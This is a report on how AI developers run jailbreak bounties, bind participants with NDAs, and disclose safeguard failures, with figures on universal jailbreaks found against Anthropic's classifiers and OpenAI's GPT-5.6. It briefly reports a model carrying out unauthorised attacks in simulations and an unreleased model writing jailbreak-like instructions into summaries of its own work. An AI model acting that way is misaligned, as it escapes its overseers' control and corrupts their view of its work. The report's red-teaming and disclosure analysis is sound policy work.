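| Classifiers | Model they protected | Computing cost (oldest version = 100) | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Universal jailbreaks found in the bounty |
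|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for request and answer | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 4 |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 1 |
| Small and large exchange classifiers | Claude Opus 4 | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0 |
| Probe and exchange classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0 |

Participants reported taking an average of 27 hours to find each of the four universal jailbreaks in the oldest version. The one universal jailbreak found in the exchange classifier took 100 hours. People spent about 1,700 hours on the latest version and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours.

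The latest version is clearly much cheaper. It probably resists jailbreaks better too, but the evidence is weaker than Anthropic's phrase "substantially more robust" suggests. The oldest version had four universal jailbreaks in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 1.1 on average, and none about a third of the time. The evidence from high-risk vulnerabilities is a little stronger, since the same calculation gives an average of 3.7, and one or none about 12% of the time. Under changed rules, participants who attacked the two most recent versions also had practice questions with rubrics and could earn more for a universal jailbreak, which should have made the bounty a harder test.

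The finding that there was no universal jailbreak also depends on the definition. For its results, Anthropic required a universal jailbreak to get answers to all eight questions, but in a footnote it defines one as a jailbreak that consistently works on a majority of the questions in a field. The one high-risk vulnerability in the latest version got answers to at least six of the eight questions, so it might meet the footnote's definition, though it didn't meet the stricter requirement.

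Anthropic's short public summary, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, mentions one universal jailbreak found in a bounty on the first generation of classifiers, presumably the one from the open contest. The four found in Anthropic's later version of the same design appear only in the full paper.

### When nobody wins

The best evidence that a bounty can miss universal jailbreaks comes from Anthropic. No bounty participant found a universal jailbreak in the version with a small and a large exchange classifier, despite 569,000 attempts. But Anthropic reports in another footnote that expert red-teamers working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks in that version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools. Anthropic doesn't say how many they found or how long it took.

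Low pay may be part of the reason. Anthropic paid out about $95,000 in the 2024 test, nearly $3,000 of it for answering surveys. Spread over its central estimate of 4,720 hours, the rest comes to about $20 an hour. The average in the open contest was about $15 an hour. Skilled security researchers can usually earn more elsewhere, and most participants in a bounty earn nothing. Pogorelec reports that under OpenAI's new rules for ordinary software flaws, regular contributors get loyalty bonuses and OpenAI pays extra for high-quality reports. By contrast, someone who spends weeks on the biology bounty and gets three of five questions answered can only hope for a smaller award at OpenAI's discretion.

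A bounty also gives participants little reason to continue once they qualify for payment. In 2024, participants were paid once an answer had half as much detail as the unprotected model's, and Anthropic acknowledges that participants might have found more powerful attacks with enough incentive. An attacker who wants to build a weapon would keep going until the instructions were complete. The results also don't cover people who never joined, including those who couldn't pass the vetting and those who refuse to sign an NDA.

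Bounty participants have advantages that most attackers lack. They get free access and know that nobody will ban them for trying. In 2024, Anthropic also described the system's design to them and told them which of their answers had passed. A real attacker would work without that help and might lose the account after a few dozen blocked requests. A universal jailbreak found in a bounty may therefore be less dangerous in practice than it looks, particularly if it took thousands of attempts to develop.

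If nobody wins a long, well-paid bounty, that is some evidence that universal jailbreaks are hard to find, at least for people like the participants. The evidence is much weaker if few people took part or they hardly tried. Anthropic has published the number of attempts for four versions of its classifiers, and the hours spent on some of them. OpenAI hasn't published either figure for its biology bounties, so outsiders would learn very little even from an announcement that nobody had won.

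The developer also learns from failed attempts. Anthropic compared the probe with other classifiers on a test set of about 7,000 exchanges from people's attempts to get information about weapons. The set included only participants whose attempts Anthropic had never used to train a classifier, which implies that it had trained classifiers on other participants' attempts.

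## What may a participant say afterwards?

Participants in the private biology bounties can say very little about them without the developer's permission, even after the developer has dealt with the jailbreak. People who report software flaws to OpenAI and Anthropic have more freedom. Someone who reports a jailbreak without joining a bounty hasn't promised to keep quiet, but risks losing their account and, at least in theory, being sued.

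### What the nondisclosure agreements cover

Participants in Anthropic's bounty may disclose that the programme exists and that they are part of it, but they need express permission to disclose anything else. Anthropic says this includes any jailbreak ("even resolved ones"), the biological questions, details of the classifiers and other safeguards, information about the models they tested, and the identity of other participants. Anthropic may publish their submissions "without further obligation" to them.

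According to OpenAI's one-sentence description, the NDA in both the GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 rounds covered all prompts, completions (the model's answers), findings and communications. Communications would include an email in which OpenAI explains why a jailbreak earned no reward. In its announcement of the permanent programme, OpenAI doesn't say what the NDA covers or whether participants may mention that they are taking part.

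Suppose a virologist finds a universal jailbreak in Anthropic's programme in March. Anthropic pays her and retrains its classifiers, and by May the technique no longer works. In October, she wants to describe the general idea at a conference, leaving out the questions and answers. She still needs Anthropic's permission, and Anthropic sets no deadline for its decision and no date after which she may speak without it. If she notices that the technique also works on ChatGPT, she apparently needs Anthropic's consent to tell OpenAI, because the ban applies to any disclosure outside the programme. For software flaws, by contrast, Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* of February 2025 asks anyone who finds a flaw affecting several AI services to report it to each company.

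Anthropic gave no confidentiality terms when it announced its programme for cyber jailbreaks, but it has a reason to prefer that participants stay silent. Its draft severity scale gives a jailbreak the lowest mark for "discoverability" if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential, and the highest if it is already public. A researcher who publishes her technique may therefore raise its severity rating.

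### How the terms for software flaws differ

Both companies also ask people who find software flaws to keep them confidential at first. Anthropic says it fully supports their right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing. In its bounty rules as of November 2025, OpenAI told finders to wait until its security team authorised publication, which the team aimed to do within 90 days of the report.

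The table compares the terms that the two companies publish. The NDAs themselves may contain more.

| Term | Anthropic: software flaw | Anthropic: biology jailbreak | OpenAI: software flaw | OpenAI: biology jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit on secrecy | None stated | None stated | OpenAI aims to authorise publication within 90 days | None stated |
| Publication after a fix | Yes, once Anthropic confirms in writing | Only with express permission | Yes, on a timeline agreed with OpenAI | No exception stated |
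| Credit for the finder | Yes, in anything Anthropic publishes, if the finder agrees | None promised | Yes, for the first report that leads to a change | None promised |
| What the company may do with the report | Use and share it to fix vulnerabilities | Use, share or publish it for safety research, model development and related purposes | Share it with "relevant partners" | Not stated |
| Appeal against the company's decision | None stated | None stated | None stated, but OpenAI explains why it lowered a severity rating | None stated |

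Anthropic and OpenAI could each delay publication of a software flaw for a long time without breaking their own rules, which weakens the finder's right to publish. Anthropic tells finders to wait for written confirmation but doesn't promise to give it by any date, and OpenAI's 90 days are only a target. Still, a finder who wants to publish can cite the company's stated support for publication, while the virologist has no similar statement to cite.

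Most jailbreaks have no complete fix, which may explain some of this. In its policy on CVE identifiers, OpenAI says it will work out a disclosure timeline with the finder once it has "a solution or sufficient mitigation". It is harder to tell when a jailbreak has reached that point. But Anthropic's wording implies that some jailbreaks do get resolved, and the ban covers those too.

### The deadline Anthropic sets for others

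Anthropic also uses Claude to find flaws in other people's software, and it sets deadlines for those who must fix them. In November 2026 it announced much shorter deadlines, which its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* applies to reports it sends from 1 January 2027. Help Net Security's *Anthropic vulnerability disclosure deadline drops to 30 days for serious bugs* compares the new deadlines with the current ones.

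| What the limit covers | Current limit | Limit from 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Publication of critical and high-severity flaws | 90 days | 30 days |
| Publication of other flaws | 90 days | 45 days |
| Publication of flaws that attackers already exploit | 7 days | 7 days |
| Wait before taking an unanswered report to an outside coordinator | 30 days | 15 days |
| Wait between a patch and full technical details | 45 days | 30 days |

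Suppose Anthropic reports a serious flaw to the volunteers who maintain an open-source program on 1 February 2027. If they haven't answered by 16 February, Anthropic will aim to bring in a coordinator. It will publish on 3 March unless the maintainers are making progress on a fix and ask for more time, in which case it may give them until 17 March. If they release a patch on 20 February, Anthropic can disclose the flaw straight away but will generally hold back the full technical details until 22 March. Anthropic may depart from these dates, for instance when a repair is exceptionally complex.

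Anthropic says the old deadlines assumed that people would write fixes at human speed and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw independently. It says neither assumption still holds, because models now help write fixes and independent rediscovery is becoming more common as models improve. If someone else is likely to find a flaw within weeks, keeping it secret for a long time mostly leaves users unaware of something an attacker may already know.

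The point about faster fixes is harder to reconcile with Anthropic's own figures. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic had disclosed 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629 of those flaws, or about 12%. Some of the reports may be recent, and some maintainers may have fixed a flaw without telling Anthropic. But some reports of serious flaws have already passed the 90-day deadline, and Anthropic is giving the maintainers 30 more days before it publishes them.

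The new policy doesn't cover jailbreaks, but the point about rediscovery could apply to them too, since people can use AI to search for new techniques. The lack of a complete fix doesn't fully explain why jailbreaks have no deadline, because Anthropic's 30-day deadline for software flaws can pass before any fix exists. Anthropic could argue that instructions for a biological weapon are more dangerous than most software flaws. That would be a good reason to withhold the instructions, but a less obvious reason to forbid participants from ever mentioning a technique that no longer works.

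Anthropic has also loosened its confidentiality rules for the partner organisations that use its Mythos model for cybersecurity work under Project Glasswing. At first, partners had to keep their findings inside the project. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported in May that Anthropic now lets them share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups and the general public, as long as they follow responsible disclosure norms.

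### The position of someone who signs nothing

A person who emails a jailbreak to a developer or posts it online hasn't signed an NDA, but she has accepted the developer's terms of service. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) found in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and several other developers prohibited much research on jailbreaks, even when researchers meant well.

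The most likely penalty is a ban. Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions over public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney, an image generator company, suspended accounts most often. It repeatedly suspended an artist who had shown that its images copied existing work. It gave no warning or refunds, which soon cost the artist hundreds of dollars, and it blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made it difficult to open a new account. A ban can do even more harm to researchers who depend on the same account for the rest of their work.

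A lawsuit is less likely but could be much worse. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act lets companies sue people who access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation. Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act lets them sue people who get around technical measures that protect copyrighted works. It is unclear whether either law covers jailbreaks, because the user only types text into a service she is allowed to use, but does so to get something the company tried to block. Longpre and colleagues take the risk seriously because companies have used both laws against security researchers. Their example from AI is the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, in which OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking.

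Criminal charges are a separate matter. In 2022, the US Department of Justice announced that prosecutors should not charge people for good-faith security research. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said that this policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research", according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. Testing whether a model writes insults, for example, may not be security research. In some countries, getting a model to produce certain images can also be a crime, whatever the tester's purpose.

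It is hard to tell how much these risks deter people. Longpre et al. report, from informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues, that some researchers showed their findings only to close contacts or studied milder attacks than they otherwise would have. They warn that their sample leaves out people who were deterred altogether, so it may understate the problem. But they also describe OpenAI's enforcement as often lax and cite about 20 papers on ways to attack released models. The terms of service didn't stop this research, though they may have reduced it.

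### Promises not to sue or ban

Longpre and colleagues proposed that developers make two promises. The first, a legal safe harbour, is not to sue people who research the developer's models in good faith and follow its disclosure rules. The developer would treat their work as authorised, waive any terms of service that forbid it and, if somebody else sued the researchers, say publicly that they had acted in good faith.

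The second is a "technical safe harbour", which protects researchers' accounts, since a promise not to sue is of limited use to a researcher who can no longer log in. The developer would make reasonable efforts not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research, offer a transparent appeal, and restore any account it had suspended by mistake. Universities or other trusted organisations could approve researchers for protected access in advance, and would be accountable for any misuse by the people they approved.

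Both promises would cover jailbreaks and any other attempt to get a model to produce something its usage policy forbids. In return, researchers would promptly report what they found and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, or longer if publishing them would break the law. This would treat jailbreaks roughly like software flaws.

Longpre and colleagues argue that a criminal couldn't get legal protection just by claiming to be a researcher, because the protection depends on what the person did, which a court can examine afterwards. Somebody who used a jailbreak to plan an attack, or published it the same day, would have broken the rules and lost the protection. Decisions about accounts are harder, because a developer has to decide whether to suspend one while it still knows little about the user. A criminal could also appeal against a suspension, and the developer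 would need people to tell criminals from researchers.

The paper also objected to clauses that let the developer alone decide who acted in good faith. Anthropic and Meta both had such clauses in 2024, and Anthropic's public bounty still had one in May 2026. A researcher who embarrasses the company may reasonably worry about how it will use this discretion.

OpenAI widened its safe harbour after reading an early draft of the proposal, adding research on model vulnerabilities and academic research on model safety. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* still found in February 2025 that no major developer offered comprehensive protection for outside evaluation. OpenAI's November 2025 rules protected research on jailbreaks only if people followed the rest of the policy, including a rule to keep vulnerability details confidential until OpenAI authorises their release. OpenAI doesn't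 make clear whether that rule applies to jailbreaks. If it does, even someone who has never signed an NDA must keep quiet to stay protected.

HackerOne (2026) turned the idea into a standard text that its customers can adopt, the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, which it announced in January 2026. Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action over good-faith research on their own AI systems, to exempt researchers from some restrictive terms of service, and to support them if third parties bring claims over authorised research. In its guide to the standard, HackerOne says that it covers research on "safety bypasses", and that a company shouldn't withdraw the protection retroactively or decide on its own whether somebody acted in good faith.

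The standard protects researchers from lawsuits better than from bans, since HackerOne doesn't mention account suspensions in either its announcement or its guide. Adopting it also doesn't change what a bounty pays for, so a company could promise not to sue over a jailbreak and still exclude jailbreaks from its rewards.

HackerOne's announcement doesn't list the companies that have adopted the standard. Its record of Anthropic's public bounty from 7 May 2026 has no entry for the AI safe harbour or for HackerOne's older safe harbour for software research. The record of the programme that Anthropic closed that day lists the older one. The missing entry doesn't prove that Anthropic declined the new standard, but Anthropic's clause on its "sole determination" of good faith conflicts with HackerOne's advice. OpenAI uses its own safe harbour for its bounty on Bugcrowd.

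### Do the agreements buy silence?

Critics of private software bounties have long complained that the NDA lets a company buy the finder's silence. Once the company has paid, the finder can't warn users or say publicly that the flaw is still there, so the company has less reason to fix it quickly.

People who study jailbreaks also worry about losing access to the model, which the company controls. Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers*, argue that AI companies implicitly threaten to ban independent researchers who demonstrate safety flaws. A researcher may therefore feel that she has to either join a private programme and give up speaking freely or work outside it and risk her account. Longpre and colleagues add that a company that picks its own testers may favour people who share its values or know its staff. They note a strong impression among researchers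 that knowing someone at OpenAI makes it easier to get into its programmes.

One argument for the NDAs is that the content is dangerous. This is a good reason to keep secret the biological questions, the model's answers and any technique that still works. The NDAs also cover how long a fix took and whether the company rejected a report that the finder thought was serious, and danger is a much weaker reason to keep those facts secret. Anthropic has published how many universal jailbreaks participants found in several versions of its classifiers, so it evidently considers some of this information safe to release.

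Developers can also point out that participants sometimes test unreleased systems. Anthropic's bounties of August 2024 and May 2025 both began with unreleased safeguards, and a company can reasonably expect testers not to describe a product before its launch. But this reason for confidentiality no longer applies after the launch. It also doesn't apply to most of Anthropic's current programme, which tests released safeguards, though the company still occasionally runs special rounds on classifiers it hopes to release.

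Nobody has to take part. A researcher who dislikes the terms can send her jailbreak to a public mailbox or publish it, but she would give up the chance of a reward and have no authorisation to test for answers about biological weapons. She also has to sign before she starts, when she doesn't know whether she will find nothing or a serious weakness that the company then leaves open for a year.

Some outsiders have chosen terms between these two. Transluce, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, treats universal jailbreaks much like ordinary security flaws. Under its disclosure policy, it tells the developer first but remains free to publish its research.

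## What do developers publish about the jailbreaks they receive?

OpenAI and Anthropic publish a fair amount about how their safeguards performed in testing, but little about individual jailbreaks. They release most of this information with a new model, in a system card or safeguards report, and both keep a more detailed version private. Government institutes also test the safeguards, but the public learns of some of their findings only through the developers.

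### Anthropic's safeguards report

Anthropic applies protections called AI Safety Level 3 to models that might significantly help people with basic scientific training to obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Its safety policy requires it to assess whether these protections are good enough. In May 2025, it published a shortened version of one such assessment, the *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report*.

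In a notice at the front, Anthropic says the internal version has more detail on sensitive matters, such as proprietary information, information that could help attackers, and analyses it was still refining. It doesn't say how much it removed, but it later mentions leaving out the details of its threat models and how it meets the standard when a model runs on a partner's systems.

Anthropic says its bounty and other red-teaming revealed "a small number of potentially effective jailbreaks". It doesn't give the number or say how many came from the bounty. It says it has "effective remediations available" for all of them, which leaves open whether it had already deployed them. It is unclear whether the "small number" includes any of the five universal jailbreaks in the bounty results Anthropic published in January 2026.

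Developers report other bounty findings only as percentages. Anthropic tested two sets of classifiers on attacks that, in an earlier bounty, had drawn out at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. The older classifiers blocked 93.1% of these attacks and the new ones blocked 98.3%. Anthropic doesn't describe the attacks that got through.

According to the report, rewards ranged from $1,500 to $26,000. Anthropic calculated that a skilled person who needed 50 hours to find a high-quality universal jailbreak would earn $520 an hour, but 50 hours was the average for only the few people who had succeeded in its open contest. Anthropic also pays outside firms to watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. It says it may raise its rewards if it finds that universal jailbreaks are worth more than it pays.

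Anthropic publishes planned repair times but not actual ones. It can often adjust a classifier within 1 to 10 days, but may need weeks or months to deal with an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness. Its response and speed depend partly on how powerful the jailbreak is and whether it is widely known.

Anthropic tested the quick kind of repair on about 16,000 prompts from its 2024 red-teaming, which it split in half by date. It used language models to write variations on the attacks in the first half, trained a classifier on them, and tested it on the second half. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 11% to 0.53%, but false alarms on difficult but harmless biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. Making the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it another hour or two, though Anthropic says deployment can add days. All the prompts came from the same test of the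 same prototype, so the later attacks probably resembled the earlier ones more than a stranger's new technique would.

Anthropic forecast that highly effective universal jailbreaks would be publicly available on no more than 10% to 20% of days, or about 37 to 73 days a year. To check this, outsiders would need to know when each such jailbreak became public and when Anthropic fixed it.

The report's appendix describes a detailed study of one jailbreak, which an expert red-teamer had developed. Anthropic split 24 people with a scientific or technical background but no experience in biology into three equal groups, and asked them to write a plan for acquiring an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, one had a model without safeguards, and one had a model with safeguards and a tool that applied the jailbreak for them. Biosecurity experts graded the plans. The jailbreak group did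 about as well as the internet-only group, and the group using the model without safeguards did significantly better than both.

Each group had only eight people, so Anthropic could easily have missed a small benefit from the jailbreak. The gap between the jailbroken model and the unprotected one is stronger evidence that this jailbreak made the model much less useful, especially since Anthropic gave the jailbreak group an extra day because of technical problems. Anthropic warns against assuming the same of other jailbreaks. It doesn't say how long this one took to find or whether the company had fixed it.

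### OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6

OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, with Sol as its flagship model. OpenAI calls the safeguards chapter of its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) a "public summary" of an internal report. The chapter leaves out some details, such as information that might help attackers.

OpenAI searched for universal jailbreaks with automated attacks, using the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on a single A100, a powerful AI chip. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. With blocking switched off, the model succeeded at 83.0% of the tasks with the jailbreak and 83.6% without it, so this attack hardly reduced the model's abilities, unlike the one in Anthropic's trial. With the safeguards on, the jailbroken model's success rate was 10.0%, and it fell to zero after OpenAI strengthened them. The zero applies only to that attack, and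 a reworked version might do better.

Four private red-teaming organisations also tested the safeguards for more than a month, starting on 3 June. OpenAI says it dealt with everything they found before launch. It doesn't name the organisations or say how many jailbreaks they found. It published the card 36 days after they got access, so each repair must have taken about five weeks at most. OpenAI doesn't mention its biology bounty in the chapter, although it had opened a round on GPT-5.5 in April.

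In the most serious finding, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. Some got the model to carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and writing exploits. They also appeared not to lower its scores on public tests of hacking ability. Unlike a real attacker, AISI had help from OpenAI, which gave it the exact wording of the safety policies, immediate feedback on what the classifiers had flagged, and the written reasoning of the AI system that decides whether to block an answer.

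OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks AISI had reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. OpenAI makes a stronger claim about the four private organisations, saying it had mitigated all of their findings.

OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing the unflattering result that AISI broke GPT-5.6's cyber safeguards every time, but a reader in a hurry would miss it. At the start of the card, OpenAI lists the six most important things to know about the model. One is that OpenAI tested the safeguards more intensively than for any earlier release and repairs jailbreaks as people report them. The list doesn't mention AISI's result.

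### What the institutes' work adds

AISI doesn't seem to have published its own account of the GPT-5.6 jailbreaks. Its website listed no posts on the subject as of 25 November 2026, so outsiders have to rely on OpenAI's account of how its own safeguards failed. AISI is evidently willing to publish bad news about OpenAI's models in other areas, since it reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra, the successor to GPT-5.6, carried out unauthorised attacks in simulations more often than OpenAI's earlier models had.

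AISI's own publications on jailbreaks are often more general. In February 2026, AISI described Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, released two months earlier, draws on tests since November 2023. AISI could get past the safeguards of every system it tested, though protection varied between companies, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025). Davies, whose team has tested the safeguards of most leading developers over two years, said in a talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, that the team had broken every leading model but that developers' work on safeguards had made this much harder.

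OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes this kind of testing in more detail. UK AISI tested OpenAI's biology safeguards from May 2025 until the release of GPT-5 in August, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports. It responded to some by changing the product, to others by changing how it enforced its policies, and to others by retraining classifiers. The problems UK AISI found included faults in the product's configuration that let harmful material in or out without triggering moderation.

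AISI concluded that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, its testers needed sophisticated techniques to find a universal jailbreak and triggered many warnings in the process. OpenAI had turned off account bans for AISI, but an ordinary user who triggered that many warnings would probably be banned.

The 2025 tests were on biology, while the GPT-5.6 findings were on cyberattacks. AISI needed only hours the second time, but that doesn't show that OpenAI's safeguards got worse, because limits on cyberattacks are harder to enforce when OpenAI allows a lot of work that both attackers and defenders do. On OpenAI's own difficult test cases for GPT-5.6, its monitoring caught 94.8% of the biology cases but only 80.6% of the cyber ones. OpenAI doesn't say whether AISI tested GPT-5.6's biology safeguards, so the absence of biology jailbreaks from its account isn't evidence that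 those safeguards held.

In the 2025 post, OpenAI is much more forthcoming about two software flaws in ChatGPT Agent found by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). An attacker could have used them to control the computer systems the agent was using in a session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. CAISI first thought other protections would prevent anyone from exploiting the flaws. It then combined them with a technique for hijacking the agent, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. The post gives no repair times for the dozen or more reports about OpenAI's biology safeguards.

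### The GPT-5.6 jailbreaks as a postmortem

OpenAI's account of AISI's findings is seven sentences long. The table sets its contents beside the main fields of a postmortem.

| Field | What OpenAI disclosed |
|---|---|
| Summary | AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round |
| Impact | The jailbroken model could do long hacking tasks and seemed as capable as before; nothing on whether anyone outside the tests used a similar technique |
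| Detection | AISI's testers found the jailbreaks, with access that attackers don't have |
| Timeline | Many jailbreaks took hours to develop; no dates, and no number of rounds or jailbreaks |
| Root cause | Nothing |
| Resolution | OpenAI worked to reproduce and mitigate each reported jailbreak; nothing on what it changed or whether AISI confirmed the final repairs |
| Time to fix | Nothing |
| Remaining weakness | AISI expects to find similar jailbreaks |
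| Lessons | Nothing |
| Action items | More testing with AISI; no dates |

The empty field for the root cause probably matters most to other developers. OpenAI writes elsewhere in the card that a fast classifier first decides whether a conversation concerns biology or cybersecurity, and if so, a slower model judges whether to block the answer. AISI's jailbreaks may have kept the classifier from detecting the subject, or led the slower model to classify the request as legitimate. They may also have used a gap in the written policy, in which case both models worked as designed. Another company with a similar system would need a different repair in each case, and OpenAI could disclose which of these happened without revealing any prompts.

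If similar jailbreaks still work at launch, publishing which part failed would also show attackers where to look. This is a good reason to wait, or to tell only other developers, but it gets weaker once OpenAI has replaced the part that failed.

Without a measure of impact, it is also hard to judge how bad the jailbreaks were. OpenAI published the success rate on CyberGym with all safeguards running for its own automated attack, but not for AISI's jailbreaks. Those could have been slightly more effective than the automated attack or nearly as effective as removing the safeguards.

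In later announcements, OpenAI says that it concentrated on the system surrounding the model for GPT-5.6, then put further work into the model's own training for GPT-6 Astra. It also says that Astra is "significantly more robust" to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, citing internal and external testing. These may be the lessons and action items missing from the July card, but OpenAI doesn't connect them to AISI's findings in these passages.

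Outsiders have learned much more about a recent break-in at OpenAI. Researchers at the security company Hacktron AI used Claude to find flaws in OpenAI's systems and reported them to its bug bounty. The Wall Street Journal covered the case, and Rai's *OpenAI tightens AI safety rules as Claude exposes flaws in its systems* retells it. The researchers exploited a flaw in Discourse, the software that runs OpenAI's community forum, and got login tokens that also worked for ChatGPT and for GitHub, where OpenAI stores code. They reached an employee's ChatGPT account and a private code repository, and proved they had access by submitting a change to the code. OpenAI reviewed the incident and fixed the flaws.

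A security team at another company can respond to that account by checking whether the company runs Discourse and whether a login to its forum also opens more sensitive systems. With OpenAI's account of the AISI jailbreaks, the team can only assume that its company's own cyber safeguards are probably weak too.

### Figures that are missing

The first column below lists figures that appear in neither Anthropic's safeguards report nor the safeguards chapter of the GPT-5.6 card, although the companies may have published some of them elsewhere. The second column lists the nearest figures from the documents covered so far.

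| Missing figure | Nearest published figure |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak reports received in a year, across all channels | Anthropic: 113 reports in its 2024 test. OpenAI: "more than a dozen" from AISI in 2025 |
| Share of reports that the company confirmed | Anthropic: no universal jailbreak among the 113 reports |
| Median time from report to repair | Anthropic: a plan of 1 to 10 days, or weeks to months. OpenAI: one business day for two flaws in ChatGPT Agent |
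| Share of repaired jailbreaks that later worked again, perhaps in altered form | OpenAI: its best automated attack fell from 10.0% to 0%; AISI expects to find jailbreaks similar to those it reported |
| Confirmed jailbreaks by severity | Anthropic: "high-risk" and universal jailbreaks in four versions of its classifiers |
| Cases in which somebody misused a jailbreak before its repair | None |

Most of the closest available figures come from organised tests and show almost nothing about the forms and mailboxes, which are the only channels for most people who find a jailbreak. If Anthropic fixed ten jailbreaks reported to its mailbox last year, the documents would not show whether ten people had written in or a thousand.

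The time to repair is probably the most useful of the missing figures. Anthropic's argument that its safeguards are sufficient depends partly on fixing jailbreaks quickly, and it supports that claim with a plan and an experiment. Publishing just the median repair time for the past year would let outsiders compare the plan with what happened, without revealing any jailbreak technique. The number of reports is harder to interpret because it may rise when a company raises its rewards or invites more testers, even if the safeguards have improved.

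Outsiders can get this kind of information about software flaws from Project Zero's repair figures and Anthropic's running totals of the flaws Claude finds in other people's programs. Anthropic could presumably count its own jailbreak reports in the same way, though partial fixes would complicate the count. Severity is also hard to compare without a common scale. Business Standard's *Explained* reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has only just released the first version of one, for jailbreaks of cybersecurity safeguards.

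OpenAI has also set itself deadlines for disclosing cases in which its models misbehave. Under a process it announced in September 2026, any employee can flag such a case. OpenAI will publish straightforward cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*, which cites Axios. Complex cases can take longer, particularly if they involve other organisations. One case in the first batch involved an unreleased model that had written jailbreak-like instructions into 27 summaries of its own work. Rai describes the process as one for misalignment, meaning that a model acts against its developer's intentions, so it presumably doesn't cover jailbreaks that outsiders report.

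### The companies' reasons

OpenAI and Anthropic both say that publishing some details would help attackers. OpenAI gives this reason for shortening its safeguards report and for withholding its scenarios of novel biological threats, which it has shown to selected outsiders. Anthropic also cites commercial confidentiality and the wish not to publish unfinished analyses.

As with the nondisclosure agreements, the danger to the public is a better reason to keep working jailbreaks secret than to withhold the number of reports or the median repair time. An attacker might use the median repair time to estimate how long a new jailbreak will last, but Anthropic has already published its planned range of repair times. Anthropic has a reason to delay publishing unfinished analyses, but it could publish them when they are done.

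Commercial confidentiality is harder for outsiders to assess. Details of a classifier's design may be valuable to a competitor, and a partner may want its own systems kept secret. But a high count of confirmed jailbreaks is also embarrassing, and a company that published its count would look worse than a competitor that had found just as many and said nothing. Anthropic accepted some of that risk when it published its bounty results in January 2026, and OpenAI did too when it reported that AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every round.

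## What happened when a jailbreak report reached the US government in June 2026?

In June 2026, Amazon researchers found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released that week. The US government responded by barring foreigners from Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreigners, so it withdrew both models from everyone, and Fable 5 stayed offline for 19 days. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the finding was, and outsiders couldn't judge because they had no access to Amazon's report.

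### From release to withdrawal

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding flaws in software and writing code to exploit them. Fable 5 was for the public, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing. Anthropic says it doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards in the month before launch (*Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). It also says that the US government, AISI and others spent thousands of hours testing those safeguards and found no universal jailbreak (*Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, 2026).

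The government knew the release was coming. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Miami Herald's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). A source close to the company said only that Anthropic had announced the date several times and the government hadn't objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

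Amazon has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and was one of the first Glasswing partners. Its researchers found the jailbreak while testing Fable 5 in the days after the launch. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day, according to two people familiar with Amazon cited in *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026). Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, including those of other companies. Axios reports that at least five other companies also called senior officials that evening and the next morning, but doesn't name them.

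Accounts of Friday 12 June differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Both accounts could be true if officials had discussed the jailbreak earlier but did not mention national security until the 1 p.m. call, but this is a guess.

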